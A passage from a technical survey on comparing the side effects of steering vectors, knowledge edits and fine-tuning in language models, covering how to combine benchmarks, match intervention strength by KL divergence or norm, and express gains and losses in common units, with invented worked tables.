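The result could have depended on giving all eleven side effects the same weight, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, the share of cases in which no method beat prompting on both axes was above 99.8% on both models. That share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger when the sampling favoured weights concentrated on a few measures. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find a method that beats prompting.

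There are other reasons for caution. Methods that act at a single layer all used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model. The best layers in Raj's models were between 35% and 70%, so some methods may have been at a disadvantage. On the larger model, layer 20 is near the middle, and prompting still did well. Goyal and Daumé criticize this kind of task, which requires a model to bring up a concept even where it makes no sense, so doing the task well makes responses somewhat less relevant. BBQ's ambiguous score can improve simply because a model answers less, and that gain could offset real damage in the average.

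The suite also shows that testing only in English can understate how much steering reduces relevance. Yang and colleagues also tested 13 methods on the smaller model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The vector of average differences expressed the concept as strongly as in English, but the drop in relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 on a two-point scale. Relevance fell further than in English for 11 of the 13 methods.

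### Combining several tests into one axis

A cost curve has one capability axis, so a study with several tests has to combine them or draw several curves. Here are three invented interventions, with the points each one lost on four tests (negative numbers are gains):

| Intervention | Quiz | Arithmetic | Coding | Translation | Mean loss | Root mean square | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
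| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| C | −5 | 12 | −5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 12 |

The mean ranks C first and A last, although C's arithmetic has declined as much as B's. It suits a developer who would accept worse arithmetic in exchange for better quiz answers. The mean also depends on which tasks are in the suite, so adding three more knowledge quizzes would make the damage to arithmetic look even smaller.

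Siu and colleagues use the root mean square of the changes. Squaring gives large changes more weight and prevents gains from cancelling losses. It also counts improvements as damage, so the result measures how much the model changed, like the distances between models. That is reasonable for political views, where a shift in either direction is unwanted, but less so for arithmetic.

Using the worst loss is the strictest of the three rules, and Raj applied it to MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. MMLU often limited steering on Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag often limited it on the other three models, so protecting only one of them would have allowed more damage. However, the worst result is often just the noisiest. If Raj had added the 64 GSM8K questions to the protected set, even a harmless setting that changed a fifth of the answers would have had a pessimistic bound about 9 points below zero,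 too low for any budget in the study.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixes one strength per method and then tests whether the method controls the behaviour, preserves general ability and still works when the prompt changes. A method must reach the pass mark on every test, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. The paper reports full results for refusal, with two steering methods on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the test of control, four passed on general ability, and one passed on robustness.

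The robustness score is the probability of the target answer after a prompt change, divided by its probability before. One combination averaged 97.6% but failed because its worst score was 65.3%. The only combination to pass, a steering vector on Gemma-7B, had a lower average of 95.1%, but its worst score was 82.8%.

However, prompts encoded in Base64, which turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits, gave the worst result in all eight combinations. The probability of the target answer fell to about 0.5, roughly what guessing between two options would give, so the models probably couldn't read the questions. Gemma-7B passed because its probability started lower and fell only from 0.58 to 0.48, while that of Llama-2-7B fell from 0.77 to 0.51, so the rule rewarded weak steering. Comparing steered and unsteered models on the same encoded questions would have separated the effect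 of steering from that of the encoding, as the comparison with the unedited model does in CounterFact+.

Some scores combine side effects with the target behaviour. Meng and colleagues score an edit by the harmonic mean of its success on the edited fact, its success on rephrased versions of that fact, and its neighbourhood score. If the first two are perfect, the combined score is 0.92 with a neighbourhood score of 0.79, but 0.60 with a neighbourhood score of 0.33, which is ROME's score on the harder test. As a behaviour axis, the combined score has the same problem as the overall score from AxBench, because damage to neighbouring facts looks like a weaker edit.

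The alternative is to report the results as a vector with one entry per test. One intervention is then better than another only if it is at least as good on every test. This rarely produces a ranking. If two methods were equally good and eleven independent tests each had a winner, one or the other would win all eleven only about once in a thousand comparisons. But a vector lets readers apply their own priorities. A developer of a math tutor can see from it that B and C are unsuitable, which the mean losses of 3 and 1 would not show. If the results must be reduced to a single curve and the concern is localized damage, the worst loss is a safer summary than the mean, provided that every test has enough questions.

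### Who chooses the probes, and when

The developer of an intervention usually knows best where it might do damage, but has an interest in finding none. An outside evaluator has less of that interest, but may not know how the intervention works. A fixed rule for choosing probes limits the discretion of both. CounterFact+ builds each probe from the edit, and SteeringSafety tests every behaviour in its collection other than the target. But someone still has to think of the rule. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues based the CounterFact+ rule on failures they found by inspecting test cases by hand, which they acknowledge is too slow to do on a large scale.

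Raj tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict which side effects need a probe, by steering each behaviour and measuring the other six at seven depths in each of the four models. When two steering vectors pointed in similar directions, steering one behaviour tended to move the other the same way, but the correlation was only 0.29. Ignoring signs, the correlation between the strength of the overlap and the size of the effect was just 0.04. A lack of overlap between two vectors is therefore not a good reason to skip a probe.

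Running many small tests produces false alarms, so it matters when each probe was chosen. Researchers can use a probe to confirm a suspicion if they chose it before anyone saw the results. They can also discover damage with a probe chosen after reading the model's answers, but they need fresh questions to confirm it.

Once researchers use a suite to choose a setting, it no longer counts as held out, but selecting on one kind of behaviour can still help to protect others. Siu and colleagues normally discarded settings that moved the model too far from the original on ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence. When they dropped this filter, side effects on their other datasets often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination steering. However, the GSM8K losses in Raj's study show how incomplete this protection can be.

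The same problem arises when designers build a probe into the intervention. Goyal and Daumé included examples of the behaviour they wanted to preserve when they constructed the steering vectors, and they chose steering strengths partly by how well the model kept that behaviour. The behaviour mostly held up on new questions of the same kind, but not on misleading ones. Designers could add misleading inputs to the tuning data, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection may not extend to new kinds of attack.

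A study can guard against this with three sets of tests. The developers use the first to choose the settings. The second has new questions from the same benchmarks and shows whether the choice was lucky. The third has different tasks, ideally chosen by someone else and kept from the developers until the settings are frozen. If the developers change the intervention because the third set reveals damage, that set becomes part of the tuning data, and the next version needs a new third set.

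## Matching the strength of steering, editing and fine-tuning

Even with good tests, a study can compare a steering vector, an edit and an adapter unfairly if it reports only one operating point for each, because a method may look harmless only because it was applied weakly. In Herbster and colleagues' results, the steering method with the smallest MMLU losses also changed the behaviour least. Drawing a whole curve for each method lets readers compare losses at the same behavioural gain. But many studies can run only a few settings per method, and some questions require equal strength from the start, such as whether a steering vector does more than an equally strong random disturbance. Both cases need a common scale for strength.

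### The controls each family comes with

A steering coefficient multiplies a vector, so its effect depends on the vector's length. The vector is an average of activation differences, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains how it gets shorter when those differences point in different directions. The average of two differences of length 10 has length 10 if they point the same way, 7.1 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposed. A coefficient of 1 therefore steers less strongly for a behaviour whose differences vary more in direction. Raj removed this variation in length by rescaling the vectors for all seven behaviours to the same length within each layer.

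The obvious control for editing is the number of facts to change, but methods differ in how much each edit alters the weights. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) tracked the norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the edited matrices in Llama 3 8B. Over as many as 10,000 edits, the norm doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT. Later edits can also be larger than earlier ones made with the same method. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), the norm of one matrix in GPT-J rose from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 edits when its growth was unconstrained. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives exponential growth for the squared norm. Under such growth, the last thousand edits change the weights far more than the first thousand.

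Fine-tuning has several controls, including the number of training steps and the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. The product of these two can serve as a measure of strength for some effects of training, but not all. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that avoided some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules in their own output, but took much longer to lose the ability to interpret them in text they read. The time to the first loss was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to the second was inversely proportional to its square.

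Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour after 100 steps and erodes its underlying representations after 10,000. At half the learning rate, these changes would come after 200 and 40,000 steps. Steps times learning rate is the same in both runs for the change in behaviour, but twice as large in the slower run for the erosion. Two runs with the same product can therefore match in behaviour but differ in how much their representations have eroded.

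Adapters also have a multiplier. In LoRA, it is usually a chosen constant divided by the adapter's rank, the number of independent directions the adapter can use. *Steering Awareness* (2025) used a constant of 64 and a rank of 32, for a multiplier of 2. A later variant of LoRA divides by the square root of the rank, which would give 11.3 for the same settings.

Even controls that look alike can differ in strength. *SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) compared steering with LoRA in an image generator by measuring how similar the altered images stayed to the originals. Steering at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 preserved about as much of the original images as LoRA at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so using the same number for both would have applied LoRA about twice as strongly. This ratio comes from one artistic style and one adapter, and it can't hold at every setting, because LoRA's effect on style stopped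 rising steadily at high multipliers.

### Size relative to the activations

For steering, a simple common scale is the size of the added vector compared with the activations it joins. Raj calls this the relative strength:

relative strength = |coefficient| × length of the vector / average length of the activations at that layer

Suppose the vector has length 4 and the coefficient is 3, so steering adds a vector of length 12. At a layer where activations have an average length of 60, the relative strength is 0.20. At a later layer where they average 240, the same coefficient gives a relative strength of 0.05.

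Relative strength is a reasonable guide to general disturbance. Across the settings Raj chose under the three-point budget, it had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the rise in loss on Wikipedia text and 0.57 with the fall in GSM8K accuracy. But equal relative strength does not guarantee equal effects. Raj used a relative strength of 0.20 throughout his test of how steering one behaviour moves the others, yet the average shift was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, two to six times the shifts of 0.006 to 0.016 at the other six depths.

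The scale can be extended to edits and fine-tuning. A researcher would run the original and changed models on the same text, then divide the length of the difference between their activations at a layer by the usual activation length at that layer. The result depends on the layer, because a change made early in the network can grow or shrink as it passes through later layers. It may also be a weak measure of damage, since changes in activations explained only about half of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' small network.

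### Size of the weight change

For edits and fine-tuning, the corresponding measure is the norm of the weight change divided by the norm of the original weights. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports this ratio for adapters as a percentage. The measure can't be used to compare all three families, because steering doesn't change the weights and would score zero at any strength.

The measure is also unreliable for comparing edits with fine-tuning, because the effect of a weight change depends on the input. If a layer receives the input **h**, a change Δ**W** alters its output by Δ**Wh**. For an input with two components, 10 and 0.1, a weight change of norm 1 alters the output by 10 if it responds only to the first component, and by 0.1 if it responds only to the second. ROME is designed to be closer to the second case on ordinary text, since its change responds mainly to the key for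 the edited subject. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) therefore measures both the overall size of a weight change and how strongly it acts on the activations that general tasks produce.

Interventions of similar norm can affect a model very differently. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* studied adapters trained for about eight passes over the same worked solutions. The norms of their weight factors differed by only a few percent, but the damage from a further round of fine-tuning varied fivefold. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) replaced the weight changes from fine-tuning with random ones of the same norm, in models that analyse satellite data. On an index of how well the main directions of the original weights survived, the random changes scored 0.67 in attention layers and 0.72 in the other layers, while real fine-tuning scored 0.39 and 0.37. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge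 Editing* (2025) found that repeated ROME edits to GPT-2 XL increased the norms of the edited matrices but reduced the average norm of the activations.

### Matching by off-target KL

Steering, editing and fine-tuning all change a model's next-token probabilities, so researchers can match their strengths by the size of that change. They run the original and changed models on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour, then adjust the strength of each intervention until the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities reaches an agreed value.

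Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use this method to compare steering directions, and they give a formula that shows why matching by norm goes wrong. For a small step of size *c* along a direction **v** of length 1,

KL ≈ ½*c*² **v**ᵀ**Fv**

**F** is the Fisher matrix. It describes how sensitive the model's next-token probabilities are to a small push in each direction of activation space, and **v**ᵀ**Fv** is the sensitivity for the direction **v**. (KL grows with the square of the step because it has its minimum at the original model.)

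For steering just before the logits, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, express the sensitivity as the variance of the logit changes that a step of size 1 produces, with each token weighted by its original probability. If a direction raises every logit by 2, the variance and the KL are both zero, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. If a model is split evenly between two tokens and a direction raises one logit by 2 and lowers the other by 2, the variance is 4. If the direction instead raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the variance is 1.

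Call these last two directions A and B:

| Direction | **v**ᵀ**Fv** | KL at a coefficient of 0.2 | Coefficient for a KL of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| B | 1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

At equal norm, A changes the predictions four times as much as B. For both to reach a KL of 0.1, B's coefficient must be twice A's.

Matching on KL instead of coefficient can reverse a ranking. Suppose A adds 100 frank verdicts per unit of coefficient and B adds 60. At a coefficient of 0.2, A gains 20 and B gains 12, but at a KL of 0.1, A gains 22 and B gains 27.

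Real models have far more uneven sensitivities. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated the matrix for intermediate layers of GPT-2 Small, accounting for how a push travels through the layers above. The most and least sensitive directions differed by a factor of about ten million. Two steering vectors are unlikely to lie at those extremes, but giving them equal length does not ensure that their effects are similar.

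Designers can also use KL to choose a strength. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025), for example, scales its vectors to stay within a KL limit.

### What happened when the KL was equal

Luo, Liang and Xuan tested a steering vector against sycophancy at one layer of Qwen3-14B. For each direction, they searched for a coefficient that put the KL on neutral prompts, scored over 16 tokens, between 0.09 and 0.11, without using the behaviour scores. They then measured how far each direction shifted the model's logits toward the non-sycophantic answer on 128 questions.

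The steering vector's average shift was 4.23. The comparison used 320 directions of each of three kinds. The first were random directions, and the second were random mixtures of the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most. The third were computed with the usual averaging, but a coin flip decided which answer in each training pair counted as sycophantic. These label-randomized directions keep the data and the procedure but are meant to remove the concept of sycophancy.

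| Comparison directions | Shift that 5% of them exceeded | Number that beat the steering vector | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Random mixtures of the main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Label-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The threshold was set in advance at 0.01, so the steering vector passed the first two comparisons and failed the third. A second test was based on the questions where steering worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 shifts was −1.5, so steering pushed at least seven answers the wrong way, and the vector failed this test against all three kinds of direction. The overall result was therefore negative.

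The vector may still have a specific effect despite that verdict. Reversing it changed the average shift to −3.90, so its direction matters. Nobody knows how often the second test would detect a real effect, but a vector for switching from English to French passed both tests in two models. The label-randomized directions were also less independent of the original vector than they seem. Randomizing the labels rarely cancels a concept completely, and rescaling to the same KL then restores the strength of whatever is left. A quarter of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original vector, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. All four that beat the original vector scored above 0.8.

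The plain random directions matter more for cost curves. On average, they produced a shift 26% as large as the steering vector's. Without this comparison, that part of the vector's shift would have seemed to come from its content.

Raj found almost no such effect. Random directions matched to the steering vectors by off-target KL gained between 0.000 and 0.014 on average in the four models, compared with 0.124 for the steering vectors across all settings. The studies' results may differ partly because Raj averaged steering toward and away from each behaviour together, so a disturbance that always favours the same answer would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other.

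Raj's results show that equal KL is a stricter comparison than equal norm. The steering vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the norm-matched directions in 96% of settings, of the KL-matched directions in 84%, and of the label-randomized directions in 72%. These percentages are rough because each setting had only 20 directions of each kind.

### What a KL match depends on

Methods matched in strength on one set of prompts may not match on another. Suppose a vector against flattery produces a KL of 0.02 on arithmetic problems and 0.08 on requests for advice. To reach 0.1, it needs twice as large a coefficient when the neutral prompts are arithmetic problems as when they are requests for advice. Another method may have a different ratio between the two kinds of prompt, so the choice of neutral prompts can determine which method is stronger on other prompts.

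The number of tokens scored also matters. Raj measured KL on a single next token, using 48 prompts about the other behaviours. KL adds up over a response, so an average of 0.1 per token comes to 1.6 over 16 tokens, while a total of 0.1 is about 0.006 per token. Under the quadratic formula, these two readings of "0.1" give coefficients that differ by a factor of four. Studies should also report how the scored text was generated. In Entesari and colleagues' exact formula, the steered model generates it, so early changes affect all later tokens. Scoring both models on the same fixed text leaves out that effect.

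Sometimes no match exists. Raj accepted a random direction if its KL came within 10% of the target. Overall, 94.7% of directions met this criterion, but only 82% did in Mistral. A study that drops the failures compares the steering vector only with directions that were easy to match.

The quadratic formula is an approximation that holds only for small steps, so researchers should measure the KL at the final setting instead of calculating it. Luo, Liang and Xuan warn that matching KL at one operating point gives no basis for predicting what happens at another. In their experiments, KL grew with the square of the coefficient as expected, but the behavioural effect did not keep pace with the coefficient. Matching at several KL values, such as 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, would show whether a ranking holds across that range.

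The most serious problem is using KL both to set the strength and as the capability axis. If every method has a KL of 0.1, every point lands at the same height, and the graph can't be used to compare damage. Perplexity on similar text has nearly the same problem, because KL is the extra loss on text that the original model would write. The capability axis therefore needs task scores. Matching on KL is still useful even though KL predicts those scores imperfectly. If it predicted them perfectly, methods with equal KL would always lose equal ability, and there would be no reason to compare them.

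A study that puts KL on the capability axis can match the methods by behaviour instead. Wang and colleagues steered models from one verb form to another, such as "run" to "runs", until the new form had a set share of the probability. They then compared the KL over all the other tokens. On GPT-2 Small, the five existing methods produced 1.4 to 6.5 times as much off-target KL as their own method in the median case. This comparison leaves out cases where a method never reaches the set share, so a study should also report how many cases reached it.

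Matching by training data is easier, but it equalizes resources rather than strength. *Don't Lose Focus* built steering vectors and trained LoRA adapters on the same number of examples, and *Steer2Edit* (2026) gave its fine-tuned models comparable training budgets. More examples mainly make the average behind a steering vector less noisy, but for an adapter they usually mean more training steps and so a stronger intervention. In *Don't Lose Focus*, LoRA's scores on general tasks fell steadily as the number of examples grew, while the paper's own steering method kept scores close to the original model's. This comparison is useful to someone with a fixed dataset, but it doesn't show which method reduces capability more at equal strength.

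### Edits come in whole numbers

Because a steering coefficient can take any value while edits come in whole numbers, it is easier to match the steering vector to the edits than the reverse. Suppose 100 edits produce a KL of 0.07 and 200 produce 0.13. The researcher can match the steering vector at both values rather than search for the number of edits that gives exactly 0.1. For direction B, this takes coefficients of about 0.37 and 0.51. Different sets of 100 facts will produce different KL values, so the measurement is worth repeating with several random sets.

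A computed edit can also be scaled, with the same kind of multiplier that Xu and colleagues apply to steering and fine-tuning. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, use **W** + αΔ, where Δ is the weight change that the editing method calculates. For a single ROME edit with key **k** and new value **v**, Δ**k** = **v** − **Wk**, so

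(**W** + αΔ)**k** = **Wk** + α(**v** − **Wk**)

At α = 0.5, the layer's output for "Space Needle" lies halfway between its old value and the value for Paris, but the model may keep answering "Seattle" until α reaches, say, 0.7, and then switch to "Paris".

Full strength is not always the best setting. Lee and colleagues edited 700 facts in 12 languages at once and found that the best α could be above 1. One reason may be that MEMIT, one of their two editing methods, deliberately stops short of the new values to protect other knowledge. Its formula is

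Δ = **RK**ᵀ(λ**C** + **KK**ᵀ)⁻¹

where **K** holds the keys of the new facts, **R** the gaps between the wanted and current values, and **C** a summary of the keys to protect. With a single key of squared length 4, **C** equal to the identity matrix and λ = 1, the edit closes 4/(1 + 4), or 80%, of the gap. An α of 1.25 would close the rest. Changing λ gives a second continuous control, though it also changes which inputs the edit affects.

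Scaling does not help much if the neutral prompts never mention the edited subject. A single successful edit may then have a KL close to zero, and a researcher who raised α until the KL reached 0.1 would be testing a badly damaged model that nobody would use. It makes more sense to leave the edit at its working strength and include prompts that mention the subject but ask about something else, since Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found much larger side effects on such prompts. Their share of the prompt set then partly determines how strong the edit appears, so the study has to fix that share before matching and report it with the KL.

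## Expressing gains and losses in common units

Interventions of equal strength can produce different gains and losses, which are usually measured in different units. When Sprejer and colleagues steered Llama-8B, the behaviour rating rose by 0.56 on a five-point scale and MMLU accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. Researchers can convert both results to one unit, or hold one fixed and compare only the other.

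### One gain in five units

Suppose steering raises the share of frank verdicts from 50% to 60% in one chatbot and from 95% to 99% in another. Asking for frankness in the prompt instead raises the shares to 55% and 98%.

| Unit | 50% → 60% | 95% → 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 4 |
| Share of headroom | 20% | 80% |
| Standardized effect | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 1.65 |
| Multiple of the gain from prompting | 2.0 | 1.3 |

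Headroom is the distance to the best possible score, which is 50 points for the first chatbot and 5 for the second. The standardized effect divides the gain by the standard deviation of a single verdict before steering, where a frank verdict counts as 1 and a flattering one as 0. The log-odds of a share *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and they rise from 0 to 0.41 for the first chatbot and from 2.94 to 4.60 for the second.

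Percentage points show how many more users get a frank verdict. Headroom and log-odds give more weight to how much flattery is left, and flattery fell by a fifth in one chatbot and by four fifths in the other.

If two methods are applied to the same model and evaluated on the same tests, changing the unit can't change which one scores higher on any single test, so the same points stay on the frontier. But it can change the steepness of the curve and reverse a ranking based on averages. Suppose method A raises one behaviour from 50% to 60% and leaves another at 95%, while method B leaves the first at 50% and raises the other to 99%. A's average gain is higher in percentage points (5 against 2), but B's is higher in log-odds (0.83 against 0.20).

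Log-odds are very sensitive to small changes in a percentage near 0% or 100%. With separate samples of 400 verdicts before and after steering, the standard error is about 0.14 for the gain of 0.41 and 0.55 for the gain of 1.65. The evidence for the two gains is therefore about equally strong, although one is four times as large. Log-odds are also defined only for probabilities and shares, so they can't be used for a judge's average rating of 60 out of 100.

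Ratings can be standardized instead, but the result depends on how much the prompts vary. A gain of half a point is an effect of 0.5 if the original ratings have a standard deviation of 1, but an effect of 2 if the prompts are so alike that the standard deviation is 0.25.

Comparing a method's gain with the gain from prompting is useful because a developer can nearly always try a prompt first. In Sprejer and colleagues' tests on Llama-8B, prompting raised the behaviour rating from 2.78 to 2.98, and steering raised it by nearly three times as much. This unit doesn't work for losses. Prompting barely changed MMLU accuracy, and dividing by a loss close to zero gives a meaningless number. A badly written prompt also makes every other method's relative gain look larger.

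On the capability axis, the counterpart of headroom is the part of the score above what guessing would achieve. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25% on average, a fall from 70% to 60% removes 22% of that part, and a fall from 35% to 30% removes half of it. Yang and colleagues' combined score divides each loss by the full range of its measure, so the fall from 70% would count as the larger loss.

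### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues express both axes in log-odds. They describe steering, LoRA and the fine-tuning of selected weights with a single formula, so they can vary the strength of all three with one multiplier, *m*.

To measure the outcome, they take a prompt with two opposed answers. For a request to review a restaurant, one answer might praise the food and the other criticize it. The model's total loss on an answer is *L*, so the probability of that exact answer is *e*^−*L*. With *P*₊ for the probability of the wanted answer and *P*₋ for that of the opposed one,

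preference = log(*P*₊/*P*₋) = *L*₋ − *L*₊

utility = log((*P*₊ + *P*₋)/(1 − *P*₊ − *P*₋))

Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours. Utility measures how likely it is to give either of them, and Xu and colleagues treat this as its competence at the task. Here is an invented example:

| | *L*₊ | *L*₋ | *P*₊ | *P*₋ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 2 | 3 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 1 | −1.48 |
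| After steering | 3 | 6 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 3 | −2.90 |

Preference has risen by 2, which multiplies the odds of the wanted answer over the opposed one by 7.4, but utility has fallen by 1.42, which divides the odds of getting either answer by 4.1. The wanted answer has become less likely, and preference has risen only because the probability of the opposed answer has fallen by a larger factor.

For a forced choice between two letters, preference is Raj's score π expressed in log-odds. Utility is the combined probability of the two letters, which π does not measure, also expressed in log-odds.

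Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility over a range of intervention strengths on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The interventions targeted psychopathy, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. The curves had similar shapes for all three kinds of intervention. Preference levelled off at high strength, and utility was highest near zero strength.

They describe these shapes with a decay factor *D*, which represents how well the rest of the network can still use the altered activations:

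*D*(*m*) = (1 + (*m* − *m*₀)²/*s*)^−*p*

preference = (α*m* + β)*D*(*m*) + *c*

The factor *D* equals 1 at *m*₀ and shrinks with distance from it, at a rate set by *s* and *p*. At low strength, *D* is close to 1, so preference grows in proportion to *m*. At high strength, the decline in *D* cancels this growth. The formula for utility has its own decay factor and constants but no α*m* term, because Xu and colleagues assume that a concept's steering direction points neither toward nor away from competence.

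The formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in most cases, and 83% in the worst case on the main data. This supports the theory less than it may seem to, because the preference formula could fit many smooth curves well. It has up to nine adjustable numbers, since the decay factor has separate constants for positive and negative strengths. For the test questions, Xu and colleagues refitted the formulas instead of predicting the new curves from the old constants, and one of those fits explained only 70% of the variation.

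The similar shapes don't show that the three kinds of intervention reduce utility by the same amount for a given gain in preference. Each curve is plotted against *m*, which means something different for a vector than for an adapter. Plotting utility against preference would remove *m* and give a capability cost curve with both axes in log-odds.

Xu and colleagues also used the two quantities to design a training method, SPLIT, which lowers the loss on both answers while widening the gap between them. On Gemma, SPLIT raised the judge's rating of the AxBench concepts from 0.48 out of 2 for the unmodified model to 1.85 with a steering vector, 1.78 with LoRA and 1.85 with selected weights. RePS, an earlier training method, had slightly higher overall AxBench scores than SPLIT for LoRA and for selected weights, but with only 80 test responses the differences are too small to matter.

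### Whether utility measures competence

The split into preference and utility assumes that the model is equally able to produce both answers. Suppose the critical review is worded clumsily. When the model praises a restaurant, it writes the exact praising answer 30% of the time, but when it criticizes one, it writes the exact critical answer only 10% of the time. Steering then changes how often it praises, and nothing else:

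| Share of reviews that praise | *P*₊ | *P*₋ | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.99 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.05 | −1.39 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.01 | −0.94 |

Utility rises by 0.44 when steering favours praise and falls by 0.61 when it favours criticism, although the model writes equally good reviews throughout. Xu and colleagues found that utility sometimes rose slightly as the steering strength moved away from zero. They suggest that the original model was not quite at its best setting, but uneven pairs of answers could also cause the rise. Using a differently worded pair would test this.

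Utility is also a valid measure only if two particular answers represent all the acceptable ones. If steering moves probability from "The food was excellent" to "Every dish was delicious", utility falls even though the review is no worse.

Long answers make this problem worse. If two 50-token answers each have a loss of 1 nat per token, utility is about −49, and an extra loss of 0.02 nats per token lowers it by 1. Xu and colleagues therefore allow the average loss per token to be used instead of the total. But average losses of 0.5 and 0.6 convert to probabilities of 0.61 and 0.55, which add up to more than 1, so the utility formula would require the logarithm of a negative number.

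Even with well-matched short answers, utility is measured only on the prompts used for the target behaviour. A model could lose the ability to do arithmetic without any change in its restaurant reviews. Like perplexity on a fixed text, utility can also miss failures that appear only when the model generates its own text.

Measuring preference and utility in the same unit doesn't determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other. A fall of 1 in log-odds takes a 99% success rate to 97% but a 50% success rate to 27%, and few developers would consider those losses equal.

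### Holding the gain or the loss fixed

A matched comparison does not require an exchange rate between gains and losses. Researchers can choose a behavioural gain and compare the losses of the methods that reach it, or choose a loss and compare the gains, as Raj does with capability budgets.

The colleague's adapter for the poetry chatbot gained 38 frank verdicts and lost 4 points on the quiz and 3 in arithmetic. Steering gained 35 verdicts at strength 2 and 50 at strength 3. Interpolating linearly between those settings gives steering losses of about 2.2 points on the quiz and 11.2 in arithmetic at a gain of 38. The developer can compare these losses with the adapter's without deciding what a frank verdict is worth. An error of 5 verdicts in the gain would still shift the estimated arithmetic loss by almost 4 points, because steering loses 0.7 arithmetic points for each extra verdict between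 these settings.

A real example comes from work on preventative steering, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced. This method adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains on data that would teach that trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training builds less of it into the weights, and the researchers remove the vector afterwards. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 recent facts, which also made it more likely to invent things. It then compared preventative steering with ordinary steering, applied against hallucination after training.

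Both methods could return the hallucination score to its original level of about 20 out of 100, ordinary steering with a coefficient of 2.0 and preventative steering with 1.25. The difference in coefficients doesn't matter because the methods are compared at the same hallucination score. Accuracy on the new facts was 93% without steering. It was 14 points lower with preventative steering, at 79%, and 56 points lower with ordinary steering, at 37%.

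Preventative steering loses less than ordinary steering in any unit, but the size of its advantage depends on the unit. Ordinary steering lost four times as much in percentage points and 2.5 times as much in log-odds. The choice of benchmark also matters, because preventative steering left MMLU accuracy intact while the model lost 14 points on the facts it had just learned.

*Don't Lose Focus* includes a comparison that is nearly matched, although its design did not aim for one. The paper concerns attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier tokens of a text. Its method, SKOP, removes the parts of a steering vector that draw attention away from the tokens the model relies on most. For each method and behaviour, the researchers chose the strength that steered best, then measured the average loss on four tests of instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics. These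 are some of the results on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Gain on TruthfulQA | Average loss on four tests |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.3 | 25.3 |
| Same type of steering without SKOP | 20.0 | 32.9 |
| SKOP | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| SADI (adapts to each input) | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The losses are averages over four steering targets, including TruthfulQA. On the other three, ratings with and without SKOP differed by at most 0.04 on a four-point scale. The gains are therefore close to equal on all four targets, and the losses of 4.1 and 32.9 points can be compared directly.

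Comparing LoRA with SKOP requires no matching, because LoRA gained less on all four targets and scored lower on all four tests. But the table includes only one LoRA strength per target, so we can rule out only those adapters, not fine-tuning in general.

SKOP and SADI are harder to rank, since SADI gained more on TruthfulQA but also lost more ability. *Don't Lose Focus* ranks the methods on each of the eight measures and averages the ranks, which gives SKOP a better average rank (2.69) than SADI (3.38). An average rank ignores the size of the differences, and adding or removing a third method can reverse the order of two others.

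A smaller experiment in the paper measured gain and loss on the same responses, by steering the model toward seeking power while it solved 100 GSM8K problems. The power-seeking rating rose from 1.15 to 2.50 without SKOP and to 2.43 with it. Accuracy fell from 75% to 53% without SKOP and to 70% with it. In 11% of responses without SKOP, the model wrongly claimed that the problem left out necessary information, such as a pizza's price, which the question had stated.

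### Curves that cross or do not overlap

A matched comparison gives an answer for one level of gain or loss, and the answer can change at another level. Here are invented losses for two methods:

| Gain in frank verdicts | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost, steering | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Points lost, adapter | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

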